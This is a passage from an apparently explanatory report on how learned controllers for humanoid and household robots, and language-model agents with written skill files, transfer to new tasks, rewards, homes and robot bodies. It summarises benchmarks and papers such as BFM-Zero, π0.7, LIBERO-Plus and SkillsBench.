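The return figures probably exaggerate how much worse the general model was. Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare video clips of the two approaches. On the reward tasks, the raters thought both succeeded about equally often, but they found Meta Motivo's movement more natural in 83 per cent of cases and the specialist's in 4 per cent. A reward for moving forwards quickly does not require the robot to move like a person, so a specialist can earn a high return with movements nobody wanted. Meta Motivo's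 tendency to move like a person comes from the recordings. It did poorly where the recordings were little help, such as on tasks that involve moving along the ground.

### BFM-Zero on a physical robot

Meta Motivo worked only in simulation. Li and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, adapted the method for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. They trained the resulting controller, BFM-Zero, on 40 recordings totalling about 2.4 hours of movement, with 1,024 simulated robots running in parallel. Training took about 192 million steps, equivalent to 44 days of movement at 50 commands a second.

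A simulator can provide the exact position and speed of every body part, but the real robot has only its own sensors. *F* and *B* were given the full information during training because they aren't needed once the policy has its task vector. The policy received joint positions and velocities, the body's rotation speed, the direction of gravity and its own recent commands. If the legs respond more slowly than usual, for example, a short history like this can show that the robot is heavier.

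The engineers also wrote six penalties by hand, for approaching a joint's limit, sudden changes in commands, contact between body parts, badly angled feet, rolling the ankles, and feet that slip. In simulation the penalties seemed to help very little, and some scores improved without them. But the real robot became highly unstable without them, so engineers who relied only on simulated scores might have removed the rules that kept it upright. The penalties are part of the trained policy, so a user who writes a new reward does not have to repeat them.

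The adaptations for real hardware reduced performance. On 24 reward functions, with a maximum return of 500, a version with full information and fixed physics scored 299 in simulation, while the version that could run on the robot scored 222, a drop of 26 per cent. Its error in following recordings was only 2.5 per cent higher. The paper does not compare it with policies trained separately for each reward, so there is no equivalent of Meta Motivo's 61 per cent.

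On the physical G1, one model followed recordings of walking, dancing and fighting, took up a series of poses, and pursued new rewards, all without further training. When the researchers added a reward for walking backwards to one for raising the arms, the robot did both. When they pulled it to the ground, it got up and returned to its pose, although its task vector represented only the pose. These demonstrations show that a real robot can follow objectives written after training, but the paper gives no success rates for them.

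Li and colleagues measured how accurately the real robot followed six recordings. Their error measure is the square root of the summed squared errors of all 29 joints. It averaged 1.14 radians on the robot, 42 per cent higher than the 0.80 in randomised simulation. They describe the difference as only 0.0117 radians per joint, but they divided by 29, which understates the typical joint's error. Dividing by √29 instead gives a typical error of about 12° on the robot and 9° in simulation. The robot can dance with errors of that size, but they would matter more if it had to put its hand on a door handle.

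The task vector can also compensate for a change in the robot. With a 4 kg weight on its torso, the G1 lost its balance while standing on one leg and hit something within five seconds. The researchers then searched in simulation for a better vector, without changing the network, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. The network evidently already had the skill to balance with the weight, but the original vector did not activate it.

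### When the task vector misses the objective

A policy may therefore score low on a new reward because it lacks the skill or because the formula produced the wrong vector. Li and colleagues saw signs of the second problem when they varied *d*. The average return rose from 214 with 32 numbers to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024. But when they searched for better vectors on selected tasks, including some where the largest version had done badly, that version matched or beat those with 32 and 256. Sample states from human recordings gave better vectors for ordinary walking, while states from the robot's own training experience gave better ones for turning and crouching.

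*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses why the formula can fail. Averaging *r*(*s*)*B*(*s*) is equivalent to fitting the reward by least squares, which finds the weighted sum of learned features with the smallest average squared error. If the new reward is exactly such a sum, the fit is perfect. Otherwise, the fit favours whatever is common in the sample. Suppose one state in a thousand earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. A fit that predicts 0 everywhere has an average squared error of only 0.001, but gives the robot no reason to go to the rewarded state.

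They also proved that the value lost by following the fitted reward is at most

‖Δ*M*‖ × ‖Δ*r*‖,

where ‖Δ*r*‖ is the largest error in the fitted reward, and ‖Δ*M*‖ measures how much the resulting policy's visits to states differ from the best policy's. The loss is zero if either factor is zero. A reward that is wrong everywhere can therefore still produce perfect behaviour, for example if every value is exactly twice what it should be.

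Nobody knows in advance which states the best policy will visit, so as a substitute, Tu and colleagues split the sample into high-reward and low-reward states and adjust the vector to widen the gap between the two groups' fitted rewards. A second term keeps the result close to the least-squares fit. The adjustment takes less than 1.5 seconds, and it improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks with Meta Motivo's simulated humanoid.

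The gains were larger on tasks with rare rewards. In one maze, where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal, the least-squares vector succeeded 74 per cent of the time with 50 features but only 9 per cent with 500. The adjusted vector succeeded 80 to 88 per cent of the time with every number of features tested. Most of the failures with 500 features in that maze therefore came from the translation of the reward, because the policy could reach the goal when given a better vector. Someone still has to set the balance between the method's two terms, and the best setting depends on how rare the rewards are.

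### Doors, shutters and hurdles

A better fit doesn't help if the reward depends on something that isn't an input to *B*. BFM-Zero's inputs describe only the robot's own body, so a reward given in the usual way cannot specify a task such as opening a door. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) investigated whether BFM-Zero could do such tasks anyway. They kept the network unchanged and searched in simulation for a sequence of task vectors that would produce the right physical effects.

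Random changes to the 256 numbers in *z* rarely move a hand where it needs to go. Changing the joint targets directly puts the hand in the right place but can make the robot fall over. Their method combines the two kinds of search:

1. The software proposes a small change Δ*u* to the joint targets.
2. It works out which change in *z* would produce roughly that effect. For this it uses the Jacobian *J*, a table of how strongly each of the 29 joint targets responds to each of the 256 numbers. The formula is Δ*z* = *J*ᵀ(*JJ*ᵀ + λ²*I*)⁻¹Δ*u*, where λ prevents huge changes in directions to which the network barely responds.
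3. It simulates the controller with the new *z* for 0.8 s, and scores the effect on the robot and the objects.
4. After 1,024 such trials it runs the best vector for 0.4 s, then starts again from there.

The table shows how many of ten runs completed each task.

| Search method | Climb over a hurdle | Lift a shutter and pass under it | Open a door while carrying a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 3 | 7 | 10 |
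| Task vector only | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Joint targets only | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With retries and randomised physics, the combined method completed all 30 runs. Searching over task vectors alone completed 22, so the combined method is more reliable but not always necessary. BFM-Zero had never trained with a door, a shutter or a hurdle, and its reward interface could not express the tasks involving them, but its training had given it much of the coordination those tasks need.

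This is a looser kind of objective transfer than entering a reward, because people had to write more of the task by hand. Swaminathan and colleagues described the hurdle task as ten physical effects in order, each with a score and a test for completion. They used a language model to help write the code and revised definitions that allowed unintended solutions. This took up to five hours per task. The search also needs a simulator that knows the position of every object, so it cannot run live on a robot. They also trained a new policy to copy one of the motions the search had found, a climb onto a table. The policy succeeded in 96 per cent of randomised simulations, but it required retraining, and they have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

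Other controllers receive more information during training. *I-BFM* (2026) adds the movement of objects and their contacts with the robot, so a reward can depend on them. *P-BFM* (2026) lets the policy perceive the terrain but still defines rewards only in terms of the robot's body. A user can then specify just a walking speed, and the policy must determine where to place the robot's feet on stairs.

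A household robot's owner is unlikely to want to write a reward function. *OMG* (2026) converts language, audio or human movement into a reference motion for the robot to follow. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a controller that can follow targets given for only part of the body and fill in the movement of the rest. Combined, the two would resemble Figure's system, in which System 0 keeps the robot balanced and another network translates instructions into movements.

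## Household robots in unfamiliar homes and on untrained tasks

Vision-language-action models let the owner of a household robot give it instructions such as "fold the laundry" instead of writing a reward function. Engineers build these models by starting with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text and can answer questions about a picture. They then train it further to output robot movements. The goal *g* in the policy π(*a* | *s*, *g*) is then a sentence. An owner can type any sentence, including one that matches nothing in the training data, but the robot may lack the skill to carry it out. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has tested its models in homes where it had collected no data, and on tasks it had not deliberately recorded.

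### From a sentence to joint movements

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the company's model of April 2026, which has about five billion parameters. Roughly four billion come from Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. Another 860 million make up a smaller network, the action expert, which generates the movements. The two work in a cycle:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, earlier frames at one-second intervals, the positions of the robot's joints, and the prompt.
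2. The vision-language model processes all of these together.
3. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in five steps into a sequence of 50 commands, using the larger network's internal results. On most of the company's robots, which take 50 commands a second, this is one second of movement.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model computes the next sequence from new images. A conventional controller drives each joint to its commanded position.

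The action expert generates movements from noise, so it can learn to pick up a towel by either corner and choose one. KE:SAI's driving planner chooses a lane at a fork in a similar way.

Training is a form of behaviour cloning. It raises, at least approximately, the average of

log π(*a*₁, …, *a*₅₀ | *o*, *C*)

over the recordings, where *o* stands for the recent observations and *C* for the prompt. The engineers also protect what the vision-language model already knows. The action expert uses the larger network's results, but its errors do not change that network's parameters. The larger network learns about movement separately, by predicting the same commands in coded form, much as it would predict the next word of a text.

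Little of the robots' behaviour is written by hand apart from the joint controller and the geometry that converts a gripper position into joint angles. The robots have fixed or driven bases, so they don't need a balance network like the one in Figure's Helix 02. They also have no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. People remotely operated the robot through each task hundreds of times, and the model learned from the recordings. Nobody had to specify how hard to press the knife, which is the kind of tacit knowledge that Autor and Polanyi described.

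### Labelling good and bad demonstrations

Because behaviour cloning also copies faults, developers usually discard poor recordings. Ai and colleagues keep them and describe their faults in the prompt. Their data include clumsy and failed demonstrations from many kinds of robot, runs by earlier models, videos of people doing chores, and images and text from the web. The company's previous models had received only a short description of the task. A prompt for π0.7 can also contain:

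- the current step, such as "open the fridge door" within "clean the kitchen"
- subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later or at the end of the step
- the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake
- whether the commands refer to joints or to the position of the gripper.

In one example, the prompt for peeling vegetables gives a length of 8,000 steps (160 seconds at 50 steps a second), a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

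A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces the subgoal images while the robot works. It had learned from web images before the company trained it on robot recordings and human video, so it can often generate an image of the result even when there are no robot recordings for an instruction. The robot's model then only has to work out which movement leads from the current view to the subgoal. During training, the engineers include subgoals in only a quarter of the examples and randomly drop other parts of the prompt, so a user can leave these parts out.

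When the robot is working, its operators always request quality 5 and no mistakes, and they set the length to the 15th percentile for the task, which is faster than most of the recordings. These settings resemble the reward weights in Gigaflow, but they work by indicating which recordings the model should imitate. The "no mistake" label is not a constraint in this report's sense, because a robot that has learned from recordings with that label can still drop a plate.

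To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed. They trained eight models, one with labels and one without on each of four sets: the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings, and all of them. The models with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, while those without labels could get worse despite the extra data.

The labels also let π0.7 learn from other models' trial and error. Its training data include runs by specialist models that the company had trained with reinforcement learning to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. π0.7 matched these models without further training on any one task, and it assembled boxes and folded the harder laundry faster than they did. It did worse, especially in speed, without the labels or without these and other model-generated runs.

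### Homes outside the training data

Physical Intelligence had tested situation transfer a year earlier, in *π0.5* (2025). The model, also called π0.5, first writes a step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates the movements for it. The engineers put it on mobile robots in homes that were not in its training data and asked it to put away dishes, make beds and clear bedroom floors. They also trained versions that each lacked one source of data. The table shows how often the robot succeeded, averaged over the parts of each task.

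| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Putting named, unfamiliar objects in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without other robots' data from an earlier model | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from stationary robots in many places | 57% | 31% |

Training on web data made almost no difference to cleaning but helped a lot when the robot had to recognise a new kind of object. Identifying an object by name helps only if the robot can also pick it up, and removing recordings of other robots from the training data reduced performance the most.

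π0.5's performance also rose steadily as the engineers added training homes. With about 100 homes, it approached the performance of a comparison model trained in the test homes themselves. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the number of training homes at around 104. PlanTF, the driving planner trained on road works from 17 cities, improved with more places too, but it remained far behind the best planner.

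The figure of a hundred homes understates the variety of the data. It counts only the homes where the mobile robots worked, for about 400 hours in all, and the stationary robots worked in many others. Without the stationary robots' data, success with unfamiliar objects fell to 31 per cent. Although π0.5 matched the comparison model, Physical Intelligence says it often makes mistakes, both in choosing what to do and in moving, and does not always succeed at the first attempt.

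Figure has since tried its own robots in unfamiliar homes. Secondary reports from September 2026 put the success rate of its Helix 2.5 software at about 56 per cent across 30 rented homes. This is well below π0.5's 83 per cent, but the two percentages may measure different things. π0.5 gets credit for each part of a task, such as each object it puts in the right place. A robot that succeeds at each step of a five-step job 89 per cent of the time, independently, would complete the whole job 0.89⁵, or about 56 per cent, of the time. Comparing the two systems would require the same tasks and scoring.

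### A shirt-folding skill on a different robot

Situation transfer is harder with a new robot body than with a new kitchen, because the movements that worked before may no longer be possible. Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its folding data on a small, light two-armed robot. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on folding T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier and stand at the sides of the table. The training data included other tasks on these arms but no folding.

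On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms. The small robot's operators instead tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it, so copying the small robot's movements would not have been enough. In a simpler test, putting shirts in a bag, the small robot had used one arm to hold the bag open. π0.7 used a single UR5e arm, which could reach in from above.

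For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote operation. They knew the small robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e.

| | Average score | Shirts folded successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The average score gives credit for partly folded shirts, and the operators did somewhat better on it. Each of them had three attempts and no practice beforehand. Only the first attempt was truly new to them, so the comparison slightly favours the people. It also covers few shirts. With 30 attempts and a true success rate of 80 per cent, chance alone would typically shift the result by about 7 points. (The 80.6 per cent does not quite fit 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80 per cent and 25 would be 83.)

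The result also reflects the difficulty of operating a robot remotely. A person using her own hands would hardly fail with one shirt in five, but the operators had to work through heavy arms and imprecise grippers. The model did about as well with the same equipment. This is useful because demonstrations on industrial arms are slow and expensive to record. If skills carry over this well, a company can record them on cheap, light robots instead.

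### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

The tests of new objectives used kitchen appliances. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a post about the same model, describes a test in which the robot was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, though the company had recorded no demonstrations of loading one. After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task.

π0.7 did much better when a person coached it through the steps with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues got similar results for emptying the fryer and toasting a bagel. Earlier versions did very poorly even with coaching because they could not follow the instructions well enough. Subgoal images improved π0.7's performance further.

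In a coached run, the person supplies the plan and the robot supplies the movements, which nobody can dictate. The plan is an explicit but very coarse specification of behaviour that leaves out where to hold the handle and how hard to pull. The order of the steps is easy to write down because people designed air fryers and print instructions for them. Kambhampati thinks a system should not have to learn this kind of knowledge from examples.

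After several coached runs, the researchers used the recorded instructions to train a second model that replaces the coach, issuing each instruction based on the scene. On five tasks, the robot then did about as well alone as it had with a live coach, without any new recordings of movements. The result is not zero-shot because it required further training, but the part that produces the movements stayed the same.

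The wording of an instruction can greatly affect whether a robot succeeds. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes one of the researchers on an early air fryer experiment in which the robot succeeded 5 per cent of the time. After the team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task, the rate was 95 per cent. These figures are a recollection, not a controlled comparison of coaching with no coaching, but the result resembles what happened with BFM-Zero, the humanoid controller whose failures sometimes came from the wrong task vector. The robot had the skill, but the first description of the task did not bring it out. A failed attempt by an ordinary owner would therefore be weak evidence of what the robot can do.

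### New combinations or familiar ones

Physical Intelligence interprets these results as compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known skills in new ways. For example, a language model that can translate into French and write in a computer data format can produce a French translation in that format without having trained on the combination. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* identifies the air fryer as the company's prime example. However, the robot may have done something very similar in training.

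After a long search for such cases, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer basket in a home, one of them labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer". It also found relevant recordings in DROID, an open collection made with a different robot arm. All of these recordings looked quite different from what the robot did with the sweet potato. Some of the robot's knowledge of air fryers probably came from images and text on the web.

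This makes simple replay unlikely but does not rule out a close match elsewhere in the data. Ai and colleagues concede that related skills may appear there under another label or as an incidental part of another task. For example, pulling out a drawer and pushing it back is much like opening and closing a fryer. They argue that compositional generalisation is essentially the recombining of such skills, and that an owner who wants the job done will not care where the skills came from.

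That is a fair answer for the owner of one air fryer, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to predict what the robot will do next. If the model needs a near match for each new task, its success will depend on which appliances are in the data, and it may fail on an unusual one. If it can combine general skills such as pulling, lifting and inserting, it should cope with most appliances that people open in ordinary ways.

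Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks and retrained the model. It did much worse on short tasks that it had no recordings of, such as scooping rice into a cooker. Removing a random fifth did far less damage, so the loss came from the missing variety, not the smaller amount of data. But the varied fifth is also where near matches to an unusual task are most likely to be, so the result is expected whether variety itself helps or the model relies on those near matches. A better test would be to remove every recording that involves a fryer, a drawer or any other sliding container, and then try the sweet potato task again.

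The shirt-folding result is stronger evidence of recombination because the company knows whether it recorded folding on its own UR5e arms, whereas it may not know everything its data contain about air fryers. The model had learned to fold on another robot and to use the UR5e on other tasks, and it combined the two.

Two more of the team's tests show that π0.7 can follow instructions that conflict with its training. In the recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the opposite, π0.7 followed the instruction far better than its predecessors, which tended to repeat the recorded behaviour. Following instructions this well also means that it will throw dishes away if told to. In the second test, it had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although all the recordings showed the reverse, and it needed subgoal images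 to succeed. Both are clear cases of objective transfer, because the scene stays the same and only the goal changes.

### What altered benchmarks found

Many vision-language-action models score above 90 per cent on LIBERO, a robot benchmark of simulated tasks with objects on tables and in kitchens. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that the models achieve these scores largely by memorising which movement goes with which scene, without really understanding the instruction.

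*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the tasks in seven ways and measured success after each change. OpenVLA is a widely used open model, and OpenVLA-OFT is a later version with better fine-tuning.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
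| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Arrangement of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| Overall | 15.6% | 69.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT performs well with a new background but fails two times in three when the arm starts from a different position. A model that had memorised a path from one starting point would fail this way. So would ALVINN if it were trained without shifted images, because in both cases the recordings do not show how to get back to the usual path. The failures attributed to memorisation may therefore be partly due to demonstrations that are too similar.

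The 79.5 per cent for reworded instructions is harder to interpret, because rewording would not affect a model that relied only on the scene. To test whether a model uses the instruction, researchers have to change what they ask the robot to do, as Ai and colleagues did with the rubbish and the dishes.

Newer models do much better on these tests. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports that its robot model scores 87.8 per cent overall on LIBERO-Plus and 96.2 per cent when the robot's starting position changes. In the same paper, π0.5 scores only 2.1 points lower overall. So the sensitivity to starting position was a weakness of particular models and their training, not of vision-language-action models in general. ΔWAM still has difficulty with new camera angles and large rearrangements of the objects.

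None of these benchmark results include π0.7, which was trained on far more varied data than a set of simulated demonstrations. They are still a reason to discount any success rate, including Physical Intelligence's, that was measured in the same set-up as the training data.

### Reliability, speed and transfer by task

Rivière and Denain compared what robots could do on concrete tasks as of February 2026, shortly before π0.7. These are some of their findings:

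| Task | Reliability | Speed | Transfer demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human | Many kinds of object, in a fixed setting |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% over 24 hours | 60% of human | New locations |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About a fifth of human for simple items | 50 new items in a new home |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | 95%, by the company's account | A quarter of human | None |
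| Tidying a bedroom | Often fails at first | Slow | New homes and objects |
| Unlocking with a key | About 52%, averaged over a set of similar challenges | A fifth of human | None |
| Cooking a simple meal | Unclear, only parts attempted | About half of human for those parts | None |

The most reliable robots work in surroundings that people have arranged to suit them, which Autor called environmental control. Amazon's warehouse arm, for example, works in an area without people and calls for help when it cannot handle an item. Homes are not controlled in this way, and Rivière and Denain regard transfer as the main obstacle to household robots. They advise readers to assume that a robot cannot do a demonstrated task elsewhere unless someone has shown that it can.

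They worry less about speed. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but few people would mind if the laundry took all afternoon while they were out.

π0.7 changes part of this picture. The survey found that developers still had to fine-tune their models for the hardest tasks, and that robots had barely used kitchen appliances other than dishwashers. Two months later one model was making espresso without task-specific fine-tuning and loading an air fryer with coaching. Its reliability still falls when the task is new. Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data, and between 60 and 80 per cent for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

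Whether an 80 per cent success rate is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. A badly folded shirt does little harm, because someone can shake it out and start again. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot cannot undo a mistake in timing when it cooks, and that the worst failures in a kitchen are dangerous. A robot that succeeds at four in five new tasks could therefore be useful for laundry long before it is safe to let it cook unsupervised.

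## Language-model agents: trained skills, written skills and unfamiliar games

A software agent's failures usually do less damage than a kitchen robot's, because developers can run the agent in a sealed copy of a computer and reset the copy afterwards. This makes software agents easier to train by trial and error. Most developers now build them on large language models, the kind of network that π0.7 uses to interpret its instructions.

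### From predicting text to taking actions

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection, which gives it broad knowledge but no task. They then train it to imitate good answers, and finally use reinforcement learning on problems whose results a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. Someone has to write the checker, but not a method for solving the problems. Suppose the model attempts one programming problem eight times and two attempts pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, which gives +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure before rescaling. Training then makes text like the passing attempts more likely.

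To act, the model needs a harness, the software that connects it to tools, files and memory. The harness sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with, for example, a command to run the tests. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model in this loop as the policy. In the notation of the opening section, *s* is the text the model receives and *a* is its reply. The harness determines what *s* contains, which has a large effect on the results below.

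### A card game with new rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether a skill still works when the rules change. They used an open model with 11 billion parameters and two tasks. In the first, the model gets four cards and must use each card's value once to make 24. During training, a jack, queen or king counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. With a jack, an 8, a 5 and an ace, 10 + 8 + 5 + 1 makes 24 under the old rule. One solution under the new rule is 11 + 8 + 5 × 1.

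The second task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions as its actions ("northeast") and then had to use relative ones ("slightly left"). The researchers also changed what the model saw, switching from black cards to red ones in the first task and from New York to cities around the world in the second. They took a model that had already had some imitation training, then gave one copy more of it and another copy reinforcement learning. Both copies got equal computing power in the tests with new rules.

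| Change after training | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| New direction words, streets as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| New direction words, streets as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
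| New cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in every row, and further imitation lowered it. The clearest success is situation transfer to new cities. The card game is a weaker success, because the model still fails 85 times in 100 with the new values. The figures for new direction words measure accuracy on single steps, not whole routes. If errors were independent, a model with 91.8 per cent accuracy per step would complete a ten-step route only about 43 per cent of the time.

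The starting model could use relative directions, but more training on compass directions cut its score on them from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent. The recorded answers never depended on the sentence that listed the permitted actions, so the model could ignore it, much as ALVINN ignored the road and steered by the ditch. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reinforcement learning also used only one rule and did less damage. That may be because it adjusts answers the model itself produces and so changes less of what the model could already do.

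The comparison has other limits. Reinforcement learning failed completely when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial imitation, because the model rambled and never produced an answer that could earn a reward. It also failed to correct a model that had been given too much imitation training, which kept applying the old card values. The gains also depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after a checker responded. Success under the new rule rose by 6 points with ten checks and by half a point with one. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by filtering the examples used for imitation, on the view that part of the weakness comes from the data rather than the method.

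### Between mathematics, code and tools

A new field is a bigger change than a new card value. Developers mostly train agents on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, but want the benefit to extend to fields where answers are harder to check. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 per cent in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 per cent in other fields.

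A small coding model accounts for much of both averages. It gained 30 per cent in its own field and lost 23 per cent elsewhere. If every model counts equally, it contributes 1.7 of the 2.87 points gained and 1.3 of the 3.19 lost. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on subjects such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on code helped with mathematics, but neither helped with law or medicine. These are small models from early 2025, so the effects may differ in size in the largest models of 2026.

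Other studies disagree about which fields help each other. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, code and science benefit from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and reading tables gain little. The paper attributes this to pretraining, which has already covered the first three thoroughly, so reinforcement learning brings out that knowledge even when the practice problems come from other fields. If so, reinforcement learning adds less knowledge than the scores suggest, and it can bring out little in fields that are rare in the pretraining text.

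Working habits seem to transfer better than subject knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a model trained to use a code interpreter only on mathematics problems also used it well on other kinds of reasoning. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), models practised mathematics with feedback from a teacher. Their first attempts at coding problems were no better afterwards, but they improved more over the following turns. The gains can be small. *ROSS* (2026), which trains a model on selected parts of its own attempts, raised a score for multi-turn tool use from 44.1 to 45.6 after mathematics training and from 46.3 to 49.4 after code training.

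Tool use is also sensitive to changes in the tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, built a test environment that let them vary the users' requests, the available tools, the tools' responses and the subject area. These changes made both agents trained by imitation and agents trained by reinforcement learning perform worse, to varying degrees. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that most researchers test their trained agents on tasks and interfaces much like those used in training, so developers may often miss such failures.

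### Skills as folders of text

If training does not cover a task, developers can give the agent written instructions. Voyager, a 2023 system by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, used the language model GPT-4 to write short programs that played the building game Minecraft. When a program worked, the system stored it in a library with a description and retrieved it for later tasks. Voyager could use the library in a new Minecraft world for tasks it had not attempted before, without any change to GPT-4's parameters.

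In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, which apply a similar idea to office and programming work. Each skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, templates or reference documents. The harness first shows the model only each skill's name and a short description. The model opens the full instructions when they look relevant, so a large library takes up little of its context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. By spring 2026 public collections held about two million skills, including some duplicates. The median instruction file was under 5 kilobytes, about two pages.

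*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these folders help. Its 87 tasks span eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity, and most would take a specialist more than an hour. Each agent attempted every task three times with the relevant human-written skills and three times without, and a fixed program checked the results. The skills had to cover a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away a task's answer. The request never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find them itself.

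Skills raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 points. The gain was largest in natural science (29 points) and smallest in mathematics (10) and software engineering (12), the two fields on which developers train models most heavily. On one network intrusion detection task, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5 per cent. MiniMax M2.7, a small model, did slightly better with skills than the stronger GLM 5.1 did without them.

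Three of the agents also wrote their own skills before attempting each task:

| Model and harness | Pass rate without skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

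The self-written skills did harm for several reasons. Some agents never opened the folder they had written, some spent effort on writing that should have gone into the task, and some wrote wrong instructions with confidence. Only the last is a failure of knowledge, so the result does not show that models cannot write useful skills. The agents also wrote the skills before trying the task, whereas Voyager stored a program only after it had worked in the game, and human specialists write from experience. Newer methods such as the one in *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) let agents improve their skills over time, but their scores are hard to compare with earlier ones because the set of SkillsBench tasks has changed between versions.

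The gain of 16.6 points probably overstates what an ordinary user would see. While building the benchmark, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and every remaining task came with suitable skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark, criticises earlier tests for supplying suitable skills and would let agents choose from whatever library is installed, as they must in practice. Part of the gain might also come simply from giving the model more relevant text, since the comparison did not include other text of the same length.

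### Why incomplete instructions can work

The expert systems of the 1980s also stored specialists' knowledge as text, and they failed wherever the specialist had left something out. A modern skill leaves out far more, because its author writes down the steps an outsider would not think of and the model's training supplies the rest. For example, a skill might tell the agent to correct inconsistent dates in a spreadsheet before adding up the months. A conventional program would need a list of every date format and a rule for deciding whether 03/04 means March or April. A language model was trained on countless documents containing dates, and it can check the other rows for a date such as 25/04, which shows that the day comes first.

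This partly gets around Polanyi's paradox. Specialists still write down only what they can put into words, but the agent reading it already has some knowledge. Unlike Kambhampati's employee who refuses to read the manual, the agent can use written instructions. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) also points out that an agent can use a tool it never trained on only if it understands the documentation, because it has no remembered pattern of commands for that tool.

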